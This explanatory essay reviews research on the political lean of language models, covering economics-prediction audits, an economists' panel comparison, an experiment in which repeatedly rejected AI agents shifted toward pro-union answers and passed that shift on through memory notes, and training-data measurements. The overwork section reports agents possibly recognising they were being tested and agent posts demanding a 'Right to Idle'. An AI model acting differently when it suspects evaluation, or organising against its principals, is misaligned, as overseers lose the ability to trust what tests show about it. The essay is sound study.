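Lee and colleagues acknowledge the base rate and ran several checks. In one, they had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding, then compared 352 findings from each side with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so greater difficulty, at least as GPT-5 mini rated it, does not explain most of the lower accuracy on pro-market findings. But the guesser would still show a gap after this matching too, since its accuracy on each side does not depend on how many findings of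 each kind are in the test.

The regressions also can't rule out that the models habitually guess the side that is usually right. The researchers adjusted for the model, the subject and the difficulty, and also for the result itself in case the models tend to predict increases. The odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher when the pro-intervention side was right, so a general tendency to predict increases can't be the whole explanation. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with average gaps of 7.4 to 9.6 points for closed models and 13.1 to 14.6 for open ones.

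The error score is more useful here because the guesser scores exactly zero on it. The guesser wrongly takes the pro-intervention side on 57.7% of 371 findings and the pro-market side on 42.3% of 507, which is about 214 errors in each direction. GPT-5.2 scores +0.8, close to the guesser's zero, despite its gap of 10 points. Qwen 3-8B, Grok 3-mini and Llama 3.3-70B score well above zero, so they took the pro-intervention side more often than the base rate explains.

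A model that was equally accurate on pro-market and pro-intervention findings, and whose errors always took the opposite side, would score −15.5, because the 507 pro-intervention findings give it more chances to err toward the market. The negative scores therefore don't show a pro-market lean, and Claude Opus 4.6 is close to even-handed on this test.

The best evidence for a real lean comes from two Qwen models that the researchers tested before and after post-training. Post-training made both models more accurate. The guesser's gap shrinks as it learns more answers, whereas these models' gaps grew, from 11.5 to 16.4 points and from 9.9 to 20.3. Their error scores rose from about zero to +9.6 and +16.9. Post-training seems to have pushed both toward the pro-intervention side.

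Published results are also an imperfect standard because leading journals select which findings to print, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In American minimum-wage research, that selection seems to have favored pro-market results. Lee and colleagues also found in *EconCausal* that models correctly predicted "no significant effect," which many minimum-wage studies report, only 19% of the time. Three economists who tried a small sample of the economics questions also struggled, getting 36% right, compared with 56% for closed models.

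The most recent releases in the test had the smallest gaps, and today's models are newer. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the size of effects in studies that came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for guessing the average effect from the other papers. A model that used only base rates could not have beaten that guess, so Astra must be using details of the individual studies. But Vivalt did not score the errors by political direction, and nearly all the studies were randomized trials, which governments rarely use to study minimum wages.

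### Comparing models with a panel of economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used economists' opinions as the standard. They collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions. The responses come from the Economic Experts Panel, run by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with a proposition and how confident they are. Gürdal and Torul told 15 models to answer as expert academic economists, choose one of five options from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", justify the choice in a sentence or two, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

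A model scored an exact match if it chose the economists' most common answer. In 2015 the panel considered whether a gradual rise in the federal minimum wage to $15 would leave employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower." National Review (2021), a conservative magazine, reports that 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain. "Uncertain" would be the exact match, and "Agree" and "Disagree" would both be near matches, one step away, even though they contradict each other.

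Gemini 3.0 Flash had the most exact matches, at 64.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. Grok 4.1 had the fewest, at 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched exactly on 58.9% of propositions but was within one step on 96.6%, the highest share of any model. All the models did worse where the economists were divided, so a model's overall match rate overstates its agreement with economists on questions like the minimum wage.

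The wording of a proposition can change the apparent consensus. In 2021 the Kent Clark Center asked whether a $15 minimum wage would "lower employment for low-wage workers in many states," and 45% agreed, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by FEE, a free-market advocacy group. Judith Chevalier of Yale pointed out that the 2021 question used "lower" where the 2015 one used "substantially lower." A model could agree with the 2021 proposition and disagree with the 2015 one without being inconsistent.

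The models chose "Strongly Agree" in 0.1% of their responses, compared with 13.1% for the economists, or about 16% when the 17.9% of economists' responses that gave no opinion are excluded. Counting both degrees of agreement, the models agreed in about 60% of their answers and the economists in 57%, again excluding responses with no opinion. The models were uncertain half as often as the economists, and Grok 4.1 chose "Uncertain" less than 1% of the time. Gürdal and Torul attribute the rarity of "Strongly Agree" answers to post-training that discourages strong opinions, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

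### Market-oriented votes, interventionist reasoning

To look for ideology, Gürdal and Torul grouped some of the economists by institution. They classed those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as "Saltwater", a nickname for economists who see more need for government intervention, and those at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as "Freshwater", or market-oriented. They then used a regression to compare how often a model gave the same answer as each group on the same proposition.

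The votes of 10 of the 15 models matched those of Freshwater economists more often than those of Saltwater economists, but the differences were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Freshwater economists 3.8 points more often, and Saltwater economists 1.9 points more often, than it matched economists in neither group. For GPT-5.2, the two figures were practically equal.

An economist's university is also a crude guide to ideology. In the poll on a $15 minimum wage, Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth wrote that many workers produce less than $15 an hour, while his colleague Richard Thaler wrote that the literature suggests minimal effects on employment.

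The models' written justifications leaned in the opposite direction. For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications, one for each answer from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree." Software converted the samples and the models' own justifications into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Each model's justification was then placed on the five-point scale according to the samples it resembled most.

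Claude also wrote justifications in the style of three real economists. The study treats Daron Acemoglu and Emmanuel Saez as interventionist and John Cochrane as market-oriented. On the 346 propositions where the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane were far apart, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu, and Grok 4.1 was slightly closer to that of Cochrane. The detailed results show a Freshwater bias in the models' votes and the opposite lean in their reasoning, although the study's abstract gives the impression that the reasoning has a Freshwater bias.

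The evidence about reasoning is weak. One language model imitated all three economists, and it was also among the 15 models tested. Across all propositions, the models' average distances from Acemoglu (1.10) and Cochrane (1.16) were nearly the same. Embeddings also tend to place a sentence and its negation close together, so "a $15 minimum would cost jobs" may look much like "a $15 minimum would not cost jobs."

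On average, the method placed a model's reasoning 0.6 to 0.9 steps from the model's chosen answer. Gürdal and Torul interpret this as models holding back their stronger views when they choose an answer. The gap could just as well be measurement error.

### How both results can hold

Lee and colleagues found that chatbots' errors lean toward intervention, while Gürdal and Torul found that chatbots' votes were slightly closer to those of market-oriented economists. These results are compatible, because a chatbot can match a group of economists without leaning in its direction.

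Suppose the proposition is that the government should raise the minimum wage. Of ten Saltwater economists, five strongly agree, four agree and one is uncertain. Of ten Freshwater economists, five agree, two are uncertain and three disagree. A model that answers "Agree" takes the pro-intervention side, but it matches five Freshwater economists and only four Saltwater ones. Models that almost never choose "Strongly Agree" will miss more matches with whichever group chooses it more often.

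The data offer some support for this explanation. All 15 models were less likely to match more confident economists, by an average of 1.9 percentage points for each extra point of confidence. Gürdal and Torul think this happens because very confident economists often hold minority views, but the missing "Strongly Agree" answers would have the same effect.

The two studies also test different things. A model can wrongly predict that employment rose after one state's minimum-wage increase, which is a mistake about one published study, and still agree with many of the Chicago panelists that a national minimum of $15 would eliminate some jobs. The second answer is a judgment about an increase larger than any that researchers had studied, which several panelists gave as their reason for being unsure.

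### Is the lean just expert opinion?

Some of the left lean that audits record probably reflects what economists think. For *Consensus Among Economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez surveyed about 8,100 members of the American Economic Association and received 1,770 replies. They found more agreement on government policies to reduce income inequality than in earlier rounds of the survey. A model trained on recent economics could pick up the same view.

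Economists' views on the minimum wage have also changed. In a 1978 survey of the association's members, 90% of respondents agreed that minimum wages substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers, according to the Bloomberg article that FEE quotes. In 2015, 26% of the panel agreed with its proposition, but the panel was a smaller, more select group answering a different question, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the change. Still, a chatbot that plays down job losses today may be closer to current research than one that repeats an old textbook.

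Economists' opinions provide less support for a model's answers about what governments should do than for its other answers. Gürdal and Torul separated out 134 propositions containing words like "should", and every model matched the economists less often on these than on the rest, by 2.7 to 15.6 points. Agreement with economists also would not make such an answer correct, because economists have no special authority on how to weigh one worker's raise against another's job.

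The models' answers also show much less disagreement than economists' answers do. On the most contested third of the propositions, two models gave the same answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for two economists. Someone who asks a second chatbot about a $15 minimum wage is therefore less likely to hear a different opinion than someone who asks a second economist.

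## The experiment in which overworked AI agents favored unions

In most of the tests described so far, little text came before the question. In real use, a model may have worked on a task for an hour before anyone asks it something political, and the record of that work is part of its input. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether an unpleasant job changes a model's later answers about unions, redistribution and the legitimacy of the system.

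The idea for the experiment came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* that a few agents there wrote about Marxism and other agents upvoted them heavily. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces a similar exchange from an open agent network. One agent complains of "artificial muzzles", and another replies with greetings from a union that demands the "Right to Idle and Token Parity." Readers can't see the agents' instructions, and a human owner may have asked for a rebellion. An experiment removes that doubt because the researchers write all the instructions.

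### Worker C

In each session, the researchers told a model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four conditions independently:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Workload | The manager accepts the work quickly and gives specific feedback, or rejects adequate work for five or six rounds without saying what is wrong |
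| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; or more for a human-operated system |
| Manager's tone | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The researchers tested all of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in 3,680 sessions, an average of 115 per combination. They did three independent runs with Sonnet. Because both workloads appeared with every combination of pay, tone and stakes, they could isolate the effect of workload by comparing all the heavy sessions with all the light ones.

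The task did not mention ideology. Afterward, each model rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy, and what companies owe to AI. The models also wrote tweets and op-eds about their experience.

### Small shifts, mostly about legitimacy

Repeated rejection lowered the models' stated faith in the system by 2% to 5% of the scale. The scale is six points wide, so a model that averaged 4.0 after light work would average between 3.7 and 3.9 after heavy work. The effect appeared in every part of the legitimacy index and was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring."

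Imas and colleagues also report the effects in standard deviations (SD). The largest, for Sonnet, was 0.6 SD, which they call medium to large. If Sonnet's shift was the full 5%, or 0.3 points, its answers had an SD of only 0.5 (0.3 ÷ 0.6). A narrow spread is unsurprising when one model answers the same statements hundreds of times. Among people whose answers had an SD of 1.5, a 0.3-point shift would be 0.2 SD, so the 0.6 is not comparable with the effects of persuasion on human opinion.

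The researchers consider their estimates conservative because the treatment was weak. Five or six rejections may well be mild compared with what some working agents face, but the experiment did not test whether more rejections would have a larger effect.

After the heavy workload, Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and unions, more criticism of inequality, and more agreement that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such differences. The result that the models shared, on whether society needs radical restructuring, is not really about economic left and right, since someone who wants to abolish the welfare state can also think that it does.

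Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three models, which may have left it more room to move left. It also had more runs, and if these were as large as the other models' runs, Sonnet had three times as many sessions, which would make smaller shifts detectable. But extra sessions don't explain why Sonnet's shift on legitimacy was also the largest in standard deviations.

Pay and the manager's tone made little difference, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that the nature of the work mattered more than how the manager treated or paid the worker. This distinction is doubtful, because rejecting adequate work six times without explanation is also a way of treating a worker. The heavy condition combined repetition, a longer conversation, unfair rejection and a lack of explanation, and any of these could have produced the effect. The rejections also took up more text than the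 news about pay, because they filled five or six rounds while the news came only after the task.

In the tweets and op-eds, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the heavy condition from the light one, though a word can rank high on this measure even if few texts contain it. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) quotes a line from a Sonnet session, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is." It also quotes a Gemini session that called for collective bargaining rights, although Gemini's survey answers on unions did not shift. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether reading such a tweet would change anyone's opinion of unions.

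### Notes and memories

The job did not change the models' internal numbers, so on its own it does not affect new conversations. But many developers have agents write down what they learned in a file that later sessions read. In a 320-session follow-up, Imas and colleagues tested whether such files pass the shift on to later sessions. They asked models to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance working in a different setting, then gave the notes to new sessions that did the light version of the job. On average, notes from heavy sessions still shifted the new sessions' answers in the same direction.

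The notes were rarely political, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice" and, in any new job, to check whether workers can appeal or discuss decisions. Describing a bad job seems to be enough to shift political answers, even without a political argument. The researchers call this result preliminary. They also asked the model for whatever it had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflection on the job. If a developer asked only for useful methods, the notes might shift political answers less.

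*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) shows that stored facts about the user can also have political effects in newer models. When an agent's memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources it cited shifted to the right, by the equivalent of replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. All six models moved in this direction, but the change was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no significant effect. This is compatible with the Worker C result, because there the job belonged to the model's own character and came with a story of unfair treatment.

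Context also affects the advice models give on local economic questions. *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program* (Hall, 2026) describes a test in which Derek Holliday of George Washington University asked four models about data centers over 30,000 times. The models called data centers bad for a resident about six times as often as they called them good. The resident's county explained at most 3% of the variation in the advice. The advice depended far more on what residents said about themselves, especially their main concerns, such as electricity bills or water.

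### What the press got wrong

Several news reports made the overwork experiment sound more dramatic than it was. Lichtenberg writes that the models "strongly endorsed" the statement about radical restructuring. The researchers reported only that the models agreed with it more after heavy work than after light work, which could be true even if the models disagreed with it on average. Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* describes boring tasks "for hours on end", but the heavy work was five or six rounds of revision.

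The researchers compared separate sessions with different conditions. Futurism wrongly reports that they made conditions worse as the experiment went on. The study came out in February, but ThePrint dates it to May 2026. ThePrint also attributes the effect to mistreatment in general. Unexplained rejection arguably counts as mistreatment, but rude managers and unfair pay had little effect.

The word "Marxist" is an exaggeration. Social democrats also support unions and redistribution, and two of the three models showed no shift on either issue. The label came from the researchers rather than journalists. It is in the paper's title, and ThePrint quotes Hall as saying that the agents became more likely to "embrace Marxist ideologies."

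### Why would rejection change an answer about unions?

Imas and colleagues favor the persona explanation. A language model continues text in the voice of a plausible speaker, and a transcript full of arbitrary rejections resembles what frustrated employees write. The model is then more likely to answer a survey as such an employee would. ThePrint quotes Hall's hypothesis that the treatment pushes agents into "the persona of a person who's experiencing a very unpleasant working environment."

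A small change in how often this persona appears could produce the measured effect. Suppose that a frustrated-worker persona gives "Society needs radical restructuring" an average of 5, and the model's usual persona gives it 3. If the frustrated worker appears in 10% of light sessions and 25% of heavy ones, the averages are:

- light work: 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 3 = 3.2
- heavy work: 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5

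The average difference is 0.3 points, or 5% of the scale. It could come from a shift of 0.3 points in every session or from a persona that appears only in some sessions. Individual answers would help to distinguish the two, because an occasional persona should produce a separate cluster of high scores.

A model that has just had its work rejected six times and is then asked about unions and inequality could also infer that the researchers expect complaints, and answer accordingly. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment showed how far a model's answers can move toward what the questioner seems to want. The light group took the same survey, so this explanation works only if the heavy workload made the survey's purpose more obvious. The pay result counts somewhat against it, because deciding pay by a coin flip and then asking about inequality is an even stronger hint, yet it had little effect.

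The models may also have recognized the whole situation as a test. Imas and colleagues found clear signs of this in some of the models' writing and warn that it may limit how well the results apply to real work. A reader commenting under *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* suspected that a setup resembling an experiment, followed by a survey, would encourage Marxist answers, but conceded that it might discourage them instead. Test awareness, too, can explain the difference between the groups only if it was more common or had a stronger effect in the heavy sessions. That is possible, since a manager who keeps rejecting good work without a reason could make the situation look more like a test.

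The persona explanation fits the follow-up best of the three, because notes about working conditions shifted the agents' political answers without mentioning politics. But the agents also took the survey in the sessions where they read those notes, so the follow-up does not rule out the other two.

Critics have mostly objected to the idea that the models have political attitudes. The Wire argues that a model no more believes in Marxism than a calculator believes in arithmetic. A reader of the original post points out that human class consciousness depends on material interests and economic dependency, which the models lack. The reader would call the result "context-sensitive persona adoption" instead of preference drift. Imas and colleagues largely agree that the models are adopting a persona, and say they are not claiming that the agents are conscious. They and their critics disagree mainly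 about whether "drift" is the right word for a change that lasts only while the text that caused it is present.

The experiment measured the agents' survey answers and political writing, not whether they shirked or made different decisions. It therefore did not test Hall's claim to Lichtenberg that "there's no gap between what these agents say and what they do." Gab's chatbot Arya chose conservative quiz answers but often wrote left-leaning arguments, so even two kinds of answers from one model may not agree. The researchers plan to study agents' actions next.

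### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A new version of the experiment could keep the two workloads and change what comes after or around them. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change | If a persona causes the shift | If the survey suggests the answer | If test awareness causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the survey with a user's ordinary question about unions | The shift remains | The shift shrinks or disappears | The shift remains if the job still looks like a test |
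| Say that an employers' association wrote the survey | The shift mostly remains | The shift shrinks or reverses | No clear prediction |
| Make the job look like real work, but keep the survey | The shift remains | The shift remains | The shift shrinks or disappears |

The researchers could also test the persona explanation by having a model play the owner of a small bakery whose permit application the city rejects six times without explanation. People in that position often complain about regulation, so a persona drawn from their writing should move the model to the right on economics. If its answers moved left anyway, the persona of a frustrated worker would be a poor explanation. To separate the effects of repetition and unfairness, the experiment should also include a version in which the owner has to revise the application six times but gets a clear reason each time.

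ThePrint reports that Hall is running follow-up studies under more controlled conditions, with the agents in what Hall calls "windowless Docker prisons" (Docker is a tool that isolates software from its surroundings). Hall's grants program has also funded research on AI agents at work. In *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Jessica Persano describes an experiment on whether telling a model that someone is watching changes its behavior. Persano studies the manipulation of statistics, but researchers could add the same instruction to the Worker C sessions. No independent replication of the original result appears to have come out yet, and newer models have replaced all three models used in the original experiment.

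### Where the frustrated worker might come from

The persona explanation, even if it is right, doesn't show where the models learned to connect a bad job with left-wing politics. The three researchers gave Lichtenberg different answers. Hall pointed to Reddit, where users of forums such as antiwork complain about grinding jobs and blame capitalism for them. Imas doubted that anyone could trace the behavior to one source, since a textbook on the revolutions of 1848 might have contributed as much as Reddit.

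Nguyen suggested a more general association, in which doing a lot of work for none of the reward leads naturally to a Marxist view. But giving more credits to a human-operated system had little effect, which surprised Nguyen and fits this explanation poorly.

The experiment can't settle the disagreement between Hall and Imas because it did not vary the training data. Testing Hall's explanation would require otherwise identical models trained with and without the Reddit complaints. Measuring how common such complaints are in training text would at least show whether the explanation is plausible.

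## Measurements of the politics in training data

Researchers can measure how common a political view is in a model's training text only if the developer has published that text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies three models that allow this: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It estimates how much of the text is political, which way the political text leans, and whether the models lean the same way. The main results here come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, posted in September 2025, used Olmo 2 and different classifiers.

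### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Trillions of tokens are too many to classify, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples by reservoir sampling. In this method, a program reads through the dataset once and keeps a fixed number of documents, randomly replacing earlier picks with later ones so that every document has the same chance of being selected. The samples in the first version held between about 190,000 and 314,000 documents each. Doubling one of them from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the left-leaning share only from 4.1% to 4.3%, so sampling error is a minor problem.

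Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labeled each document left, neutral or right. If only one model labeled a document neutral, it received the other model's label. If one labeled it left and the other right, it received Gemma's label. "Neutral" covers political writing that takes no side, but most neutral documents were not about politics. They included casual conversation, Python code, arithmetic problems and cancer research.

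About 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents were political. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to 6.28:1. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so even a 5.4% share amounts to more than 300 billion tokens of political writing if political documents are of average length.

The first version traced where such documents came from in Olmo 2's data. The Guardian and HuffPost supplied the most left-leaning text. Right-leaning text came more often from blogs and from sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. In the smaller, more heavily filtered dataset used for the last part of pre-training, right-leaning text was almost all blog posts, and the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia were among the more prominent sources. These totals count an essay against evolution as right-leaning,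 even though it is unrelated to economic issues such as taxes or unions.

### Could the classifier have created the lean?

Neutral documents are so common that a classifier's mistakes on them can make a balanced corpus look skewed. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents has 20 on the left, 20 on the right and 960 that are neutral. A classifier that mislabels 2% of the neutral documents as left and 0.4% as right, and makes no other mistakes, would label about 39 documents as left-leaning and 24 as right-leaning, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

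Classifiers do tend to err in this direction. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often mistake neutral news for left-leaning news. The first version of the Ceron study used Llama 3.1 70B as its classifier. When tested on 4,434 hand-labeled American news articles, it called 14.1% of the neutral ones left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. The revised version's classifier may do better, but its rule that one partisan vote beats one neutral vote causes more neutral documents to be counted as partisan. Errors like these could explain the lowest ratio in the study, but they would have to be far more lopsided to explain the ratio of 6.28.

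A second check counts documents from news outlets whose politics are known, so it doesn't rely on the classifier. In RefinedWeb, the web corpus used for Falcon 2, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of all documents and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. However, about three quarters of the outlets on the list lean left, so a random pick from the list would also favor the left. After the first version corrected for this, the left's share of these news documents was 59% to 65%, depending on the dataset, a modest lean of between 1.5 and 1.9 to 1.

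### Scoring documents and models on eight issues

A left-right label says little about economics, so Ceron and colleagues also scored the political documents on eight policy issues. A language model read each document and decided whether it supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The score for a whole dataset is:

document stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

It runs from −1, if every document with a view opposes the policy, to +1, if every one supports it. One of the eight issues is "liberal economic policy." The study uses "liberal" in the European sense, meaning free markets, deregulation, privatization and competition. In RefinedWeb, 397 documents supported it and 1,153 opposed it:

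(397 − 1,153) ÷ (397 + 1,153) = −756 ÷ 1,550 = −0.49

To measure the models' own positions, the researchers used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which resemble the Danish candidate tests. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated one and a reversed one, and combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions. They drew 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. A statement's score *r* is agreements minus disagreements, divided by their sum.

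The score for an issue is an average of the scores for its statements, weighted by their absolute values so that steadier answers count for more. Suppose a model scores −0.8 on a statement in favor of privatizing railways and +0.2 on one in favor of longer shop opening hours. The plain average is −0.3, but the weighted average is (0.8 × −0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = −0.6. If a model answers a few economic statements consistently and the rest inconsistently, its economic score will therefore mostly reflect those few.

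### The economic issues

Three of the eight issues are economic. The second, "restrictive financial policy," means budget cuts, debt reduction and restraint in spending. The third is an expanded welfare state, with public healthcare, unemployment insurance and pensions. The study's document counts give these scores for Falcon 2, Pythia and Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3:

| Training data | Liberal economic policy | Restrictive financial policy | Expanded welfare state |
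|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2, pre-training | −0.49 | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Pythia, pre-training | −0.47 | −0.47 | +0.37 |
| Olmo 2, main pre-training | −0.52 | −0.56 | +0.53 |
| Olmo 2, late pre-training | −0.41 | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Olmo 2, example answers | −0.42 | −0.53 | +0.85 |
| Olmo 2, preference ratings | −0.55 | −0.78 | +0.78 |

The political documents in every dataset take the economic left's side on all three issues. The models also oppose liberal economic policy.

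In the Olmo 3 data, liberal economic policy was the only issue on which the stance was stronger in pre-training text than in post-training text. This would make it harder to attribute the model's opposition to free markets to the sample answers and ratings its developers chose. On the welfare state, by contrast, both kinds of post-training data were more one-sided than the pre-training data. But the finding on liberal economic policy may be specific to Olmo 3, because Olmo 2's preference ratings leaned against such policy about as strongly as its main pre-training text did.

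These economic scores, including the −0.49 on free markets, also partly reflect how many documents lean left or right overall. If left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 2 to 1, and every document takes its own side's usual view, every issue will score 0.33 toward the left.

There is also reason to doubt the sign of this score. To test the stance classifier, annotators labeled 200 documents from Olmo's pre-training data by hand. On liberal economic policy, they judged 40 documents supportive and 28 opposed, which gives a score of +0.18. These documents were chosen because they resembled the voting-advice statements, so they are not a random sample, and the result doesn't refute the score of about −0.5 found in the full datasets. But the contrast suggests that the score depends heavily on which documents are counted.

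One possible explanation is that Ceron and colleagues scored only documents already labeled left or right. An article that assumes competition lowers prices, without sounding partisan, would probably be labeled neutral and left out, while an attack on privatization is more likely to sound political and be counted. A model still learns from the neutral documents, and one of their 20 largest topics was capital markets, with words such as "investment," "growth" and "demand."

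The classifier was also less accurate on economics than on most subjects. Both models that the researchers tested had a precision of 73% (the share of their labels that were right) and a recall of 80% (the share of the correct labels that they found) on liberal economic policy. On migration, precision was 84% or more and recall was at least 96%. In the first version, the two human annotators agreed less on liberal economic policy than on any other issue.

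*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) studied another corpus and reached a different conclusion about economics. It examined 15 political topics in C4, a filtered copy of part of the web that developers used for older models such as T5 and PaLM. A language model rated the documents while playing people with different political views, so that the result would not depend on a single perspective. The researchers used equivalence tests to check whether any lean was small enough to count as balance. An ordinary test can't establish balance, because it may fail to detect a lean when the sample is too small.

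C4 leaned clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was relatively balanced on economic topics. This matches the audits in which models looked more progressive on culture than on economics. The balance on economics is hard to reconcile with another team's finding that documents opposing free markets outnumbered those supporting them by nearly 3 to 1, unless the difference comes from how each team selected its documents.

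### What a correlation of 0.88 can support

Ceron and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training data. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs.

The seven pairs provide limited evidence because five involve stages of Olmo 3, so the average mostly describes one model. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)], adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3), and converts back. With *r* = 0.88 and *n* = 8 issues, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. Pythia's interval includes zero, so the data don't rule out no relationship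 for that model.

The way the issues are worded raises the correlation too. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Any two sources that both lean left will therefore have four positive scores and four negative ones, and this alone makes them correlate. In the following invented example, the documents and the model lean left on everything, but the model is no further left on the issues where the documents are further left:

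| Issue | Documents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Environmental protection | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Liberal society | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Law and order | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The correlation is 0.94. If we reverse the signs of the last four rows, so that a positive score always means left, it falls to exactly zero. A correlation of 0.88 could therefore mean just that the data and the models both lean left. That is a much weaker finding than showing that models copy their data issue by issue.

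The four pre-training datasets are also very similar, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average. Wording alone doesn't explain this, since the scores for Falcon 2's and Pythia's data still correlate at 0.98 after the signs are reversed as above. If the datasets are all this similar, Falcon 2 should match Pythia's data about as well as its own, so a correlation between a model and its training data can't show that this particular dataset gave the model its views.

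Xu and colleagues (2025) had this problem too in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, which covers 32 cases decided by the US Supreme Court. They searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B rate them from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly supportive). Eight models then answered survey questions about the same cases, 30 times per case. The answers from two versions of an early OLMo model correlated with the ratings of their own pre-training corpus at 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases instead of eight issues, the 95% confidence interval around 0.63 is narrower, from about 0.36 to 0.80.

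But GPT-4o also correlated significantly with three of the open corpora, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it was trained on. Its training text may well resemble the open corpora, since most developers start from the same web. OpenAI's annotators may also have happened to give ratings that favored the same politics as web text, and the correlation fits both explanations equally well.

The Supreme Court study provides little evidence about economic views. In one case, the Court sided with farm owners who wanted to keep union organizers off their property. The 282 documents from OLMo's corpus averaged 1.47 out of 5, strongly opposing the ruling and favoring the union. But the corpus also scored about 1.5 on two rulings about access to Donald Trump's tax records, which about 85% of Democrats supported. It would be strange for documents in a left-leaning corpus to oppose those rulings so strongly,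 so scores for single cases deserve little trust.

Both studies also used language models to rate the documents' politics. If the rating model treats ambiguous text as supporting left-wing positions, and the model being tested gives left-wing answers for similar reasons, the ratings and answers will correlate regardless of the documents' content. In the Supreme Court study, Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings of a small sample (rank correlation 0.68), but this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

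Comparing models whose training sets differ more would better test whether training text affects a model's politics. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) placed older base models on the Political Compass and found them in all four quadrants. It suggests that models trained largely on web text may be more libertarian than those trained largely on older books. The models also differ in many other ways, so only an experiment that changes the training text can show that the text caused the difference.

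### The base model already points the same way

Comparing the models' stances before and after post-training gives somewhat better evidence of where the lean starts. Olmo's base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant on most issues, and both leaned against liberal economic policy. If post-training had created the lean, the base model should have had no consistent lean.

The base models' scores were much closer to zero, though, because their answers were less consistent. A model that agrees with a statement 60% of the time and disagrees 40% scores 0.2. If post-training raises agreement to 90%, the score becomes 0.8. The direction hasn't changed, but someone reading the chatbot's answers would notice a big difference. Ceron and colleagues say they can't fully tell whether post-training strengthens the lean or merely teaches the model to answer consistently.

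Other results suggest that post-training can shift a model's answers as well as make them more consistent. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which instruction-tuned models leaned further left than their base models. The two Qwen models that Lee and colleagues tested also seemed to become more pro-intervention after post-training. So pre-training may set the direction of a model's lean on many issues while post-training affects its strength. The relative influence of the two probably varies between developers.

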